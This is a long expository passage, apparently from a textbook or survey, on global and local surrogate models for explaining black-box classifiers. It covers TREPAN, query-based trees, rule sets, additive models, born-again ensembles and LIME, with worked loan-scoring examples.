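Suppose that 80% of the bank's applicants are in a cautious group whose debts average 20% of income, and 20% are in a stretched group whose debts average 50%, both with a standard deviation of 10 points. At a node that requires debts above 40%, the cautious applicants who qualify make up 0.8 × 0.023 = 0.018 of all applicants, and the stretched applicants who qualify make up 0.2 × 0.841 = 0.168, so about 90% of the draws come from the stretched group. If that group averages three years in the current job and the cautious group ten, the invented applicants at this node will average about 3.7 years. Drawing the job feature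 separately from all applicants would give an average of 8.6 years.

To choose a test, the algorithm measures how mixed the black box's answers are at a node. For a set of path conditions $C$, define the weighted Gini impurity

$$H(f, C) = \Big(1 - \sum_y \Pr[f(x) = y \mid C]^2\Big)\Pr[C],$$

which is zero when the black box gives one answer throughout. A split divides a node's inputs at a threshold on one feature. Let $H_0$ be the node's impurity before the split, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ the impurities on the two sides of the threshold. The gain is the drop in total impurity:

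$$G = H_0 - (H_1 + H_2).$$

If 40% of inputs reach a node and the model approves half of them, the node's impurity is (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2. A test that splits these inputs evenly, with 90% approved on one side and 10% on the other, leaves an impurity of (1 − 0.82) × 0.2 = 0.036 on each side, so the gain is 0.128.

Because the formula includes $\Pr[C]$, gains at different nodes are comparable, and the algorithm splits the leaf with the largest gain. This improves on TREPAN's ordering in one respect, because $G$ measures the gain that the best available test achieves. TREPAN's score measures the most fidelity a node could gain, which may be much more than any available test can achieve.

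### What the convergence theorem covers

With unlimited samples, the algorithm would compute every gain exactly and grow what Bastani and colleagues call the exact greedy tree, $T^*$. They prove that the tree $\hat T$ grown from $n$ samples per node approaches $T^*$ as $n$ increases. For any $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$, there is an $n$ large enough that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the two trees agree on at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs. The proof assumes that the input density is continuous and bounded, that no two tests tie exactly for the best gain, and that both trees are complete to the same depth. It doesn't establish how large $n$ must be, though near-ties between tests presumably increase the number needed.

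The theorem uses the black box only as the source of labels and does not guarantee that $T^*$ is close to $f$. Suppose a model approves exactly those loans between 30% and 65% of the maximum size, and all sizes are equally common. The greedy tree with a single test splits at 65% and approves everything below, so its fidelity is 70%. With a million samples, the threshold will be almost exactly 65%, but fidelity will still be 70%.

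$T^*$ needn't be the best tree of its size either, because a greedy procedure chooses each test by its immediate gain, ignoring the tests that could follow. Suppose a model approves when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, and each condition holds half the time. Testing either condition alone then gives no gain, so the exact procedure stops at a single leaf with 50% fidelity, although a tree with three tests would match the model perfectly. The theorem excludes exact ties like this one, but greedy selection can also miss useful combinations of tests when there is no tie.

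It also measures agreement on inputs drawn from the fitted mixture. If the mixture describes real applicants badly, the algorithm still converges to the right tree for the mixture, but that tree may not match the black box well on real applicants.

The theorem does support the claim that repeated runs should produce increasingly similar trees as $n$ grows. Bastani and colleagues tested this on a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. They extracted ten trees with their method and ten born-again trees, then counted how often nodes in the same position had the same feature and threshold. At 2,000 samples, the average was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for born-again trees, and at 20,000 it was 0.67 and 0.25.

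This is a large improvement, though some of it may come from making more queries, since a method that draws $n$ new inputs at every node makes many more than one that draws $n$ inputs once and filters them. Even at 20,000 samples, a third of the nodes changed between runs, so a reader shouldn't attach much meaning to any particular test low in the tree.

Bastani and colleagues compared the fidelity of their trees with that of trees grown by CART, which can't draw new inputs. For classification they used the F1 score, which combines the share of the surrogate's "yes" predictions that match the black box's and the share of the black box's "yes" predictions that the surrogate reproduces. For numerical predictions they used mean squared error, where lower is better.

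| Data set (size) | Black box | Measure | Query-based tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569) | Random forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology (366) | Random forest | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer (97) | Random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
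| Car fuel economy (398) | Random forest | Squared error | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Car fuel economy | Neural network | Squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades (382) | Random forest | Squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | Neural network | Squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |

Queries helped in every row, and also on two control policies. Many of the gains are small, as one would expect if CART already had enough data for the upper part of the tree, which provides most of the fidelity. The biggest gain in F1 is on prostate cancer, the smallest data set. Even the better tree is a poor match for the network that predicts student grades. Its squared error against the network is 4.27, while the network's own error against the true grades is only 6.60.

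### Choosing where to query

An investigator who can query any input must choose which ones to query. Craven thought sampling the whole input space evenly was reasonable for someone who wants equal fidelity everywhere. He rejected it for TREPAN because a small tree usually can't describe a network everywhere, so its few tests should focus on regions where real inputs occur.

His experiments mostly support this. Uniform sampling lowered fidelity considerably on three of his six problems: heart disease, the stress patterns of English words, and diagnosing faults in local telephone lines. Fidelity fell most on telephone faults, where TREPAN refined the tree in regions that contained hardly any real cases.

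Sampling each feature separately, as TREPAN does, can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The black-box model will score such an applicant, but its training did not constrain that score. If the model rejects all 40 real applicants who reach a node, its approvals among 960 synthetic applicants can outnumber those rejections, and the tree may label the leaf "approve".

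To measure the value of queries, Craven grew trees from the training examples alone, still using the network's labels. Fidelity fell on heart disease, word stress and promoters. It hardly changed on voting or on protein coding, which already had 20,000 examples, and it rose considerably on telephone faults. Craven thought this was because the features of a telephone fault depend on each other in many known ways, so sampling each feature separately produced misleading cases. The telephone result shows that bad queries can be worse than none, which probably makes it the most useful result in the thesis for anyone building a surrogate today.

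The thesis version of TREPAN has a partial remedy. When the training examples at a node differ significantly from those higher up the tree, it re-estimates each feature's distribution from the local examples. An applicant at the high-debt node would then get a job history typical of applicants with high debts. In Craven's tests, however, this refinement barely changed fidelity, even on telephone faults.

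The Gaussian mixture captures some dependence between features, since applicants from the stretched group have both high debts and short tenures. Within each group the features are still independent, so the quality of the queries depends on whether there are enough groups to describe the data. Bastani and colleagues list more expressive input distributions as future work.

The safest queries are real, unlabelled inputs. Molecular biologists have plenty of DNA sequences whose function is unknown, and Craven suggests using them, since the network supplies the labels. The bank's analyst could use applications that the bank never processed. Real inputs run short at deep nodes, as training examples do, so she might use them near the root and invent applicants only where she has to, while checking fidelity on real ones throughout.

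### When the black box returns only a label

TREPAN treats the black box's output as a class, which loses information when the underlying output is a number. Craven saw this with a network that predicted daily changes in the dollar–mark exchange rate. He reduced its output to "up" or "down" and extracted a tree. The tree's first test alone reached a fidelity near 80%, and further tests barely improved it. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, so tiny changes in the input flipped the label. The tree got the larger movements mostly right, and simulated trading on its predictions earned nearly the same profit as trading on the network's.

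Craven could have gone back to the network's numbers. Someone who gets only "approve" or "refuse" from a service, known as a hard label, has to find out in another way how close each decision was. Jiménez and Pujol (2026), in *Smoothing the Black-Box*, propose estimating the distance from each query to the nearest input with the opposite answer. With labels of +1 and −1, the copy then learns

$$\ell_\alpha(x) = f(x)\,\xi(x)^\alpha,$$

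where $\xi(x)$ is that distance. If the bank's model refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of income and looks at nothing else, applicants at 41% and 49% both have the label −1. With $\alpha = 1$ their targets are about −1 and −9, so the first is visibly a near miss. With $\alpha = 0$ the method reduces to copying the labels.

Estimating distances from labels alone takes many queries. One of the two algorithms scatters $m$ points around each input, finds the closest with a different label, and repeats the search around that point at a smaller scale. For 1,000 inputs, 100 scattered points and five rounds, it needs 501,000 queries. The other algorithm groups nearby inputs into clusters, and the inputs in each cluster share one set of scattered points. With 100 clusters of ten inputs and 100 scattered points per cluster, it needs 11,000 queries for the same 1,000 inputs.

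Jiménez and Pujol used neural networks and boosted trees to copy random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on six data sets. When queries were limited, distances generally improved the fidelity of the neural copies. With a million synthetic points and $\alpha = 1$, the neural copies made 7 to 17% fewer errors against the true labels than copies trained on hard labels, but disagreed with the black box 4 to 8% more often. Using distances smooths out small irregularities in the decision boundary, some of which are mistakes. This helps Jiménez and Pujol, who want to replace ageing models, but is a drawback for an investigator who wants the surrogate to show those mistakes. Choosing the best $\alpha$ for each case brought disagreement 2 to 4% below that of hard-label copies, though choosing it after seeing the results overstates the method's benefit.

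The results for boosted trees are discouraging for extracting a readable tree this way. Their disagreement with the black box rose by about 60% at $\alpha = 1$, and by 14% even at the best $\alpha$. Jiménez and Pujol attribute this to boosted trees' limited ability to fit smooth functions. A single small tree should be worse at this because it returns one constant per leaf. The distances were also much less accurate on problems with more features, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.01 to 0.07 on the two-feature problems and about 0.63 to 0.67 on the one with 60 features.

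The distances may be more useful to a tree-builder for choosing which applicants to query. An invented applicant close to the boundary gives more information about where a threshold belongs than one far from it, and the distance estimates show which applicants are close.

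## Rules, additive models and equations as surrogates

A tree is a good surrogate for a black box that decides by a few thresholds, but a poor one for a black box that adds up many factors. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on ten yes-or-no facts, worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 points. It can return 1,024 different scores, so a tree that reproduces them all needs 1,024 leaves, while a weighted sum needs only ten weights. An investigator who fitted only trees would think this simple model was complicated.

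Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, review experiments on which surrogates people can read, and the results don't agree on a best format. Readers interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than an if-then-else list, where the tenth rule applies only if the first nine don't. Trees did better than a table in a test with investment strategies. Structured text did better than both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions for an action, and in another comparison tables did better than trees and lists. Under one scheme in the review, difficulty depends on size, the new concepts a reader has to hold in mind, and the terms that keep recurring.

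### Decision sets

A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted decision sets to black boxes with BETA and its successor, MUSE. Their rules have two levels. An outer condition defines a group, such as applicants under 30, and inner rules describe the black box's decisions for that group. MUSE lets the user choose which features define the groups.

Both methods trade fidelity against overlap and length. In simplified form, the cost of a rule set $R$ on a sample of queries is

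$$J(R) = \text{disagree}(R) + a\,\text{overlap}(R) + b\,\text{length}(R) + c\,\text{uncovered}(R).$$

The terms count queries that a rule gets wrong, queries that two rules both cover, conditions in all the rules, and queries that no rule covers. The last term is necessary because an empty rule set makes no mistakes and has no conditions, so it would otherwise score best.

Overlap matters because a reader who finds one matching rule would like to stop there. Suppose three rules with six conditions in total cover all of 1,000 applicants, disagree with the bank's model on 60, and overlap on 150. Three extra conditions would remove the overlap and leave the disagreements unchanged. With a penalty of 1 per disagreement, $a = 0.1$ per overlapping applicant and $b = 10$ per condition, the overlapping rules total 60 + 15 + 60 = 135 and the separate ones 60 + 90 = 150. At $a = 0.3$ the overlapping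 rules total 165, so the longer set is better.

Yuan and colleagues warn that rule sets, like trees, can grow too large to read when they approximate a complex model. Zhou and Hu (2023) say in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* that a surrogate for a large model with complex enough behaviour will be either a poor approximation or too big to interpret easily.

### Additive models

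An additive surrogate has one curve per feature and sums their heights:

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j h_j(x_j).$$

Tan and colleagues fitted models of this kind to the outputs of neural networks. These models are appealing because a reader can examine the curves one at a time. An additive model fitted to the bank's model would have forty curves, including one showing how the score changes with debt.

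When features are independent and the fit minimises squared error, the best curve for feature $j$ is the black box's average score at each value of that feature, minus its overall average:

$$h_j(v) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_j = v] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)].$$

The averaging hides interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose half of all applicants have high debts and, independently, half are new in their jobs. The model gives applicants with both problems a score of 0.4 and everyone else 0.8. The average score is 0.8 for low debt and 0.6 for high debt, so the debt curve shows that high debt lowers the score by 0.2. That is wrong for every applicant, because high debt lowers the score by 0.4 for those who are new in their jobs and has no effect on the score for the rest.

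The additive surrogate is off by 0.1 for all four kinds of applicant, yet its R-squared is 0.67. A tree with two tests would match the model exactly. One remedy is to add a few terms that each depend on two features, but forty features have 780 pairs and a reader can only look at a handful.

### Trees with a linear model in each leaf

A model-based tree uses tests to divide the inputs into regions, and each leaf holds a small model, usually a weighted sum, instead of a constant. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, explain that if the leaf models of a surrogate tree capture each input's separate effect well, any remaining error must come from interactions between inputs, so the splits should show where those interactions are.

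Suppose the bank's score falls in a straight line as debt rises from 0 to 100% of income, from 0.9 to 0.4 for settled employees and from 0.9 to 0.1 for new ones. One split on job tenure and two straight lines reproduce the score exactly. A tree that predicts a constant in each leaf needs 10 leaves for the settled employees and 16 for the new ones to stay within 0.025 of the score.

Herbinger and colleagues compare four algorithms for growing model-based trees. SLIM (surrogate locally-interpretable models) tries every feature and threshold, fits a model on each side of the split, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. This takes a lot of computation and may favour features with many possible thresholds, because they have more chances to reduce the error by luck.

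MOB, CTree and GUIDE avoid this bias by using a statistical test to choose the feature before looking for a threshold. MOB tests whether the node's coefficients stay stable across the values of each feature, and CTree uses a different test for the same instability. GUIDE uses only the signs of the errors. If a single line fitted to all applicants usually scores new employees too high and long-serving ones too low, GUIDE would pick tenure. Research cited by Herbinger and colleagues suggests that CTree is better at detecting gradual changes and MOB abrupt ones.

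They measure readability by the number of leaves. This is fair when every tree has the same kind of leaf model, but not when a tree with linear leaves is compared with an ordinary tree, because two linear leaves can contain 82 numbers when there are forty features.

### Function trees and formulas

Jerome Friedman, another of the creators of CART, proposed a tree that reveals interactions more directly. In Friedman (2024), *Function Trees*, each node below the root holds a curve for one feature. A node's contribution is the product of the curves on the path from the root to that node, and the surrogate adds up all the contributions:

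$$g(x) = B_0 + \sum_k B_k(x), \qquad B_k(x) = \prod_{l \in \text{path}(k)} f_l(x_{j(l)}).$$

The earlier example with the hidden interaction needs two nodes besides the root, which is 0.8. The debt node contributes −0.4 for high debt and 0 for low debt. Its child, for tenure, is 0 for new employees and −1 for settled ones. A settled applicant with high debts therefore gets 0.8 − 0.4 + (−0.4)(−1) = 0.8, and a new employee with high debts gets 0.4. The number of different features on a path is the number of features that interact.

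Friedman's algorithm adds one node at a time, choosing the parent, feature and curve that most reduce the squared error, and then re-estimates the existing curves. He tested it on 10,000 noisy values of a function of eight variables. The function combined the effect of a single variable, two interactions between pairs of variables and one interaction among three variables. Nine curves explained 97% of the variance of the noise-free function.

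Formulas are more flexible still. If a model, given debt and income as separate features, refuses applicants whose debt exceeds 0.4 times their income, a formula can state the rule in one line, while a decision tree that splits on one feature at a time must approximate it in steps. Symbolic regression, the usual way of finding formulas, traditionally uses genetic programming, which represents expressions as trees and repeatedly alters and selects them. Alaa and van der Schaar's symbolic metamodels instead use Meijer G-functions, a parametrised family that includes many familiar functions, such as exponentials and sines. This lets them fit a formula to a black box by adjusting its parameters with gradient descent.

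A short formula can seem to be the underlying rule when it only fits the sampled range. Between 0 and 0.5, $\sin x$ and $x - x^3/6$ differ by less than 0.0003, but at $x = 3$ the first is 0.14 and the second is −1.5. An investigator who sampled only between 0 and 0.5 would have little reason to prefer either formula.

### Parity

Parity is a simple function that a decision tree can't represent compactly. With ten input bits, the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Flipping any bit changes the output, so every path must test all ten bits to determine it. An exact tree therefore needs a leaf for each of the 1,024 inputs.

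A smaller tree doesn't give even a rough approximation. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf whose path leaves any bit untested is right half the time, because half the inputs that reach it are odd and half are even. Every tree that tests at most nine bits on each path therefore has a fidelity of exactly 50%, the same as a tree with no tests.

Switching to rules or additive curves doesn't help much. An exact decision set for the odd inputs needs 512 rules with ten conditions each. The best additive surrogate has ten flat curves and an R-squared of 0, because fixing any single bit leaves the average output at one half.

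A small neural network can compute the parity of ten bits exactly. It has ten hidden units, and unit $k$ switches on when at least $k$ of the bits are 1. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their values, starting by adding the first. With three 1s, the first three units are on and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, while with four 1s the total is 0. Parity also has a short formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \prod_j (1 - 2x_j)\big)$, and people can easily compute it by counting the 1s and checking whether the count is odd.

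How readable parity is depends on the class of surrogate. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can rejoin, can express such patterns compactly. A diagram for ten bits needs 19 tests, because after each bit it only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd.

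A search can miss a good surrogate even when the model class contains one. Function trees can represent parity because they multiply curves, but Friedman's algorithm would stop at the root because no single curve reduces the error at the first step. In his simulated example, every interaction shows up in the average effect of at least one variable, so a greedy search can find a first curve to add.

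### Turning a forest into one tree exactly

All these surrogates approximate the black box. When the black box is an ensemble of trees, an investigator with access to the trees can build an exact surrogate. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) convert a forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every possible input.

The thresholds in the forest cut the input space into boxes, and the forest's answer is constant inside each box. Vidal and colleagues therefore only need to consider those thresholds. Let $\Phi(R)$ be the smallest depth of an exact tree for a region $R$ made of such boxes. If the forest gives one answer throughout the region, $\Phi(R) = 0$. Otherwise

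$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{splits}} \big\{1 + \max(\Phi(R_{\text{left}}), \Phi(R_{\text{right}}))\big\}.$$

The algorithm evaluates this recursion, stores the result for each region, and skips splits that can't improve on the best one so far. It needs to skip many, because eight features with nine thresholds each already give 100 million boxes.

Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Even checking that a proposed tree is exact is NP-hard. The proof starts with a logical formula with $m$ clauses. It builds one small tree per clause that votes "yes" when the clause holds, and adds $m - 1$ trees that always vote "no". This forest outputs "yes" only when every clause holds. A single leaf that always outputs "no" is therefore an exact copy if and only if the formula has no solution, and deciding whether a formula has a solution is a classic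 hard problem.

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. This table gives average leaf counts when the algorithm minimises depth:

| Data set | Forest, all ten trees | Exact tree | Exact tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 31.2 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 |
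| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 21.5 |

The breast cancer tree has the minimum possible depth but is still too large for anyone to read. Minimising the number of leaves instead still gives 890. Most of the leaves describe inputs unlike any training example, such as a pregnant man. The pruning step removes splits with no training examples on one side, which makes the trees much smaller but gives up the guarantee. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%, but accuracy does not measure fidelity to the original model.

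The method needs the forest's thresholds, so the bank's analyst, who can only query the vendor's model, couldn't use it. Its computing time also grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version is still guaranteed to produce an exact tree, but not the smallest one, and its trees were about a fifth larger on average.

Vidal and Ferry describe several compromises. Emine and colleagues keep the ensemble but remove some trees and reweight the rest without changing any of its predictions. Their algorithm searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles give different predictions, adds a constraint that rules out the difference, and repeats until it finds no more. Yajima and Matsui require the predictions to match only on plausible inputs, which avoids spending effort on implausible ones, such as a patient recorded as both male and pregnant.

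### Optimal surrogates

A solver can also search for the best approximate surrogate of a given size. Because it considers whole trees, it can find combinations of tests that a greedy program misses. Vidal and Ferry suggest using existing solvers for optimal trees, rule lists and rule sets with the black box's outputs in place of the true labels, but they don't report an experiment.

One of the programs in their survey, by Lawless and colleagues, would give the bank a set of rules, each describing applicants whom the model approves. The loss is the number of approved applicants whom no rule covers, plus, for every refused applicant, the number of rules that wrongly cover them. The solver minimises this loss under a cap on the total length of the rules. There are far too many possible rules to list, so it starts with a few and generates another only if it could lower the loss. A refused applicant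 whom three rules cover counts as three errors, so the loss isn't quite the same as infidelity.

CORELS is a solver for rule lists that finds the best ordering of a fixed collection of candidate rules. It uses branch and bound. When the beginning of a list guarantees a worse result than the best list found so far, CORELS discards every list that begins that way. It can handle hundreds of thousands of examples but only a few features, because the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

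Several studies found that optimal trees trained on true labels were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. Surrogate trees might gain about as much. But a tree is guaranteed to be optimal only on the queries the solver received, and optimization can't make a class of models more expressive, so the optimal tree for parity still has 1,024 leaves.

There may also be many near-optimal surrogates that test different features. Some solvers can list all the trees within a small margin of the best one, so an investigator can check whether a particular test appears in most of them or only in the best one.

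### Twelve methods on random forests

In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods on forests of 500 trees, using 11 simulated settings and 67 real data sets. They repeated each simulation 100 times and used ten-fold cross-validation on the real data. As a reference, they included a CART tree grown on the true outcomes.

Nine methods used only the forest's predictions. A linear model, CART, CTree, MOB (with constant leaves in this study), SLIM and GUIDE fitted these predictions directly. SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit grew new trees on the predictions and kept a weighted selection of rules from those trees. RuleFit also kept some linear terms.

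MRT, ART and inTrees used the forest's internal structure. MRT picks the forest's most typical tree, ART builds a new tree that resembles the forest as closely as possible, and inTrees turns paths from the forest into an ordered rule list. Only CART, CTree, RuleFit, MRT, ART and inTrees could handle classification in the versions tested.

| Criterion | Simulated, numerical | Simulated, classification | Real, numerical | Real, classification |
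|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the forest's predictions | Node harvest most consistent | CART and the reference tree | SLIM | inTrees, then CTree and CART |
| Using the forest's variables | Node harvest | MRT | MRT, then SIRUS | MRT, then inTrees |
| Fewest parts | ART | ART | ART | ART and CTree |
| Predicting true outcomes | SLIM | CTree on digits, inTrees on exclusive-or | SLIM | inTrees |
| Finding real effects without noise | Node harvest and inTrees | inTrees and ART | Not measurable | Not measurable |

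CART was fastest throughout, but the method that best matched the black box's predictions varied with the problem. In the numerical simulations, GUIDE and the linear model did best when effects were linear, SIRUS when two subgroups followed different rules, SLIM on a product of sine waves, and node harvest on a mixture with exponential effects. In classification, MRT did best on recognising digits, the reference tree on a noisier version of that task, and RuleFit on exclusive-or (two-bit parity).

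On real data, SLIM came closest to the forest on 23 of the 28 numerical data sets. The linear model was among the best three on 14. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend it when it does about as well, because one set of coefficients is easier to read than several.

The sizes should be compared with care because Mairhöfer and colleagues counted splits, rule conditions or coefficients, but not the coefficients inside SLIM's leaves. GUIDE often made no split, so its apparent size was zero even though it still contained a full linear model. ART's trees were short by any count, with two to five decisions in the simulations, while one MRT tree had a median of 671.

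Some rankings also leave out failures. Node harvest produced results on only 13 of the 28 numerical data sets, and ART and RuleFit on 26 each. Some runs exceeded the 24-hour limit. Mairhöfer and colleagues mostly used default settings, so tuning could change the order.

Their most important finding for model induction is that a surrogate can make similar predictions to the original model without using variables in a similar way. On exclusive-or, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but used noticeably different variables. The linear model did the same in the simulations with linear effects. In two numerical simulations, MRT chose the variables closest to the forest's, but its predictions were the furthest away. The measure of structure is fairly crude because it compares which variables the models use and not how they combine them, but a surrogate that fails even this test can't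 be a good guide to how the forest works.

A surrogate that uses the forest's variables may still be a poor guide to the data, because forests use many noise variables. In one simulation, only five of 100 variables affected the outcome, and each split chose from ten variables drawn at random. In 58% of such draws, none of the five is included, so the forest must split on noise if it splits at all. MRT inherited such splits, and in the simulation with exponential effects it used all 92 noise variables. Node harvest used none of them and found a median of 87.5% of the variables that affected the outcome. Node harvest is therefore better here for learning what affects the outcome, but explaining what the forest does requires a surrogate that includes the noise variables.

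## Explaining one prediction with a local surrogate

An applicant whom the bank has refused needs to know what counted against her, not how the vendor's whole model works. A local surrogate, fitted to inputs like hers, is meant to show this. According to Poyiadzi and colleagues, most such methods generate inputs near the chosen one, query the black box on each, optionally weight them by closeness, and fit a readable model to the results. The methods differ mainly in how they generate and weight the inputs, and these two choices can change the explanation a lot.

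### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with examples from text and images, where the numbers that the black box receives often mean nothing to a person. It has five steps:

1. Describe the chosen input $x$ by on/off features that a person can understand. For a text, each feature is the presence of a word. For an image, it is the visibility of a superpixel, a connected patch of similar pixels.
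2. Make altered versions of $x$ by switching off random features, so that some words disappear or some patches turn grey.
3. Query the black box on each altered version $z$.
4. Give each query a weight that falls with its distance from $x$.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the black box's scores, using only a few of the features.

Let $z'$ be the string of ones and zeros that records which features of $z$ are on, and let $Z$ be the set of all queries. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is then

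$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \sum_{(z, z') \in Z} \pi_x(z)\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's score for the class in question, $G$ is the set of linear models, and $g(z')$ is the surrogate's score. The proximity weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as the distance $D$ grows, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ features and infinite otherwise. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the chosen features by least squares.

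Suppose a black box scores how positive a review is, and someone wants to know why it gave "not good" only 0.1. There are just four versions to query, and each missing word halves the weight:

| Words kept | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| not, good | 0.1 | 1 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The best-fitting sum starts at 0.81, subtracts 0.57 for "not" and subtracts 0.07 for "good". The negative weight for "good" makes sense near the original review, because adding "good" to "not" lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.1. If all four queries count equally, the weights become −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", so "good" appears to raise the score.

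### Huskies, wolves and snow

Local explanations can show that a model relies on something it shouldn't. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects.

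The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?" used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning each saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

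This is good evidence that LIME can reveal a crude shortcut. It is weaker evidence of how much the explanations added, because no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without them. Snow is also something superpixels can show, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of visible and hidden patches can explain why a model would label sepia-toned photographs "retro".

They also tested LIME on models that were already interpretable, so they knew which features mattered. The models were sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any book or DVD review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average, but the test didn't check the sizes or signs of their weights.

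### The width of the neighbourhood

LIME's formula leaves the user to choose $\sigma$, and no width is correct for every question. Take $f(x) = x^3 - 3x^2$ at $x = 1$. A line fitted through the samples 0.5, 1 and 1.5 has slope −2.75, so raising $x$ appears to lower the output. A line through −1, 1 and 3 has slope +1, so raising $x$ appears to increase it. For samples at $1 - h$, 1 and $1 + h$, the slope is

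$$\frac{f(1+h) - f(1-h)}{2h} = h^2 - 3,$$

which changes sign at $h = \sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. At that width $x$ seems to have no effect at all.

Fidelity on the three samples doesn't distinguish these lines, because each passes exactly through its own three points. More queries would help. At $x = 2$ the wide line predicts −1 but the function returns −4, while at $x = 1.25$ the narrow line is off by only about 0.05. The narrow line is therefore better for explaining a small change, but the wide line is better for explaining a jump from $x = -1$ to $x = 3$, since the function does rise by 4 between those points.

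The sign change that Poyiadzi and colleagues found on the two crescents is the same effect in a trained network. They recommend fitting surrogates over a range of widths and showing how the weights change, which seems better than relying on a default width.

### What LIME's weights converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out how the weights behave as the number of queries grows. They studied LIME's standard software for tables of numbers, which cuts each feature into four bins with equal shares of the data. To make a query, the software picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value inside it. If an applicant's debts are in the top quarter, her debt feature is "on" in every query whose debts are also in the top quarter.

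The weight of a query depends on how many of its features fall outside the applicant's bins. If $k$ of $d$ features do, the default weight is $e^{-k/(1.5d)}$. Since $k$ can't exceed $d$, the weight is never less than $e^{-2/3}$, or about 0.51. The surrogate is therefore only loosely local, because an invented applicant who differs from the real one in every feature still counts about half as much as one who shares all her bins.

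If all queries count equally, the weight for feature $j$ converges to

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_j \text{ in her bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\Big),$$

where $p$ is the number of bins. This is the black box's average score in her bin minus its average in the other bins. If queries with debts in her quarter average 0.45 and all queries average 0.60, the weight is 4/3 × (−0.15) = −0.20. Garreau and von Luxburg say the formula is a good approximation whenever the default width is large, which it is when there are many features.

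The formula is a coarse version of the curves in an additive surrogate, and it hides interactions in the same way. In the earlier example, where high debt hurt only applicants who were new in their jobs, LIME with forty features and default settings would give high debt a weight of about −0.20 for both new and settled applicants. A local explanation should give high debt a different weight for each group, and it would with a narrower kernel width.

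The bins also cause problems. Two applicants who share every bin get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, even if the black box scores them differently, while applicants on either side of a boundary may get quite different explanations. Suppose the black box returns $x$, which is spread evenly between −10 and 10. The four bins then have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input of 0.1 is in the third bin, so its weight is 2.5 minus the average of the other three, or +3.3. An input of −0.1 gets −3.3. Both weights are correct comparisons between one bin and the rest, but a reader would probably take the second to mean that raising $x$ lowers the output.

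With five bins, the middle bin has an average of 0, and so do the other four combined, so the weight is 0 for either input. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect with a linear model of ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought every weight close to zero.

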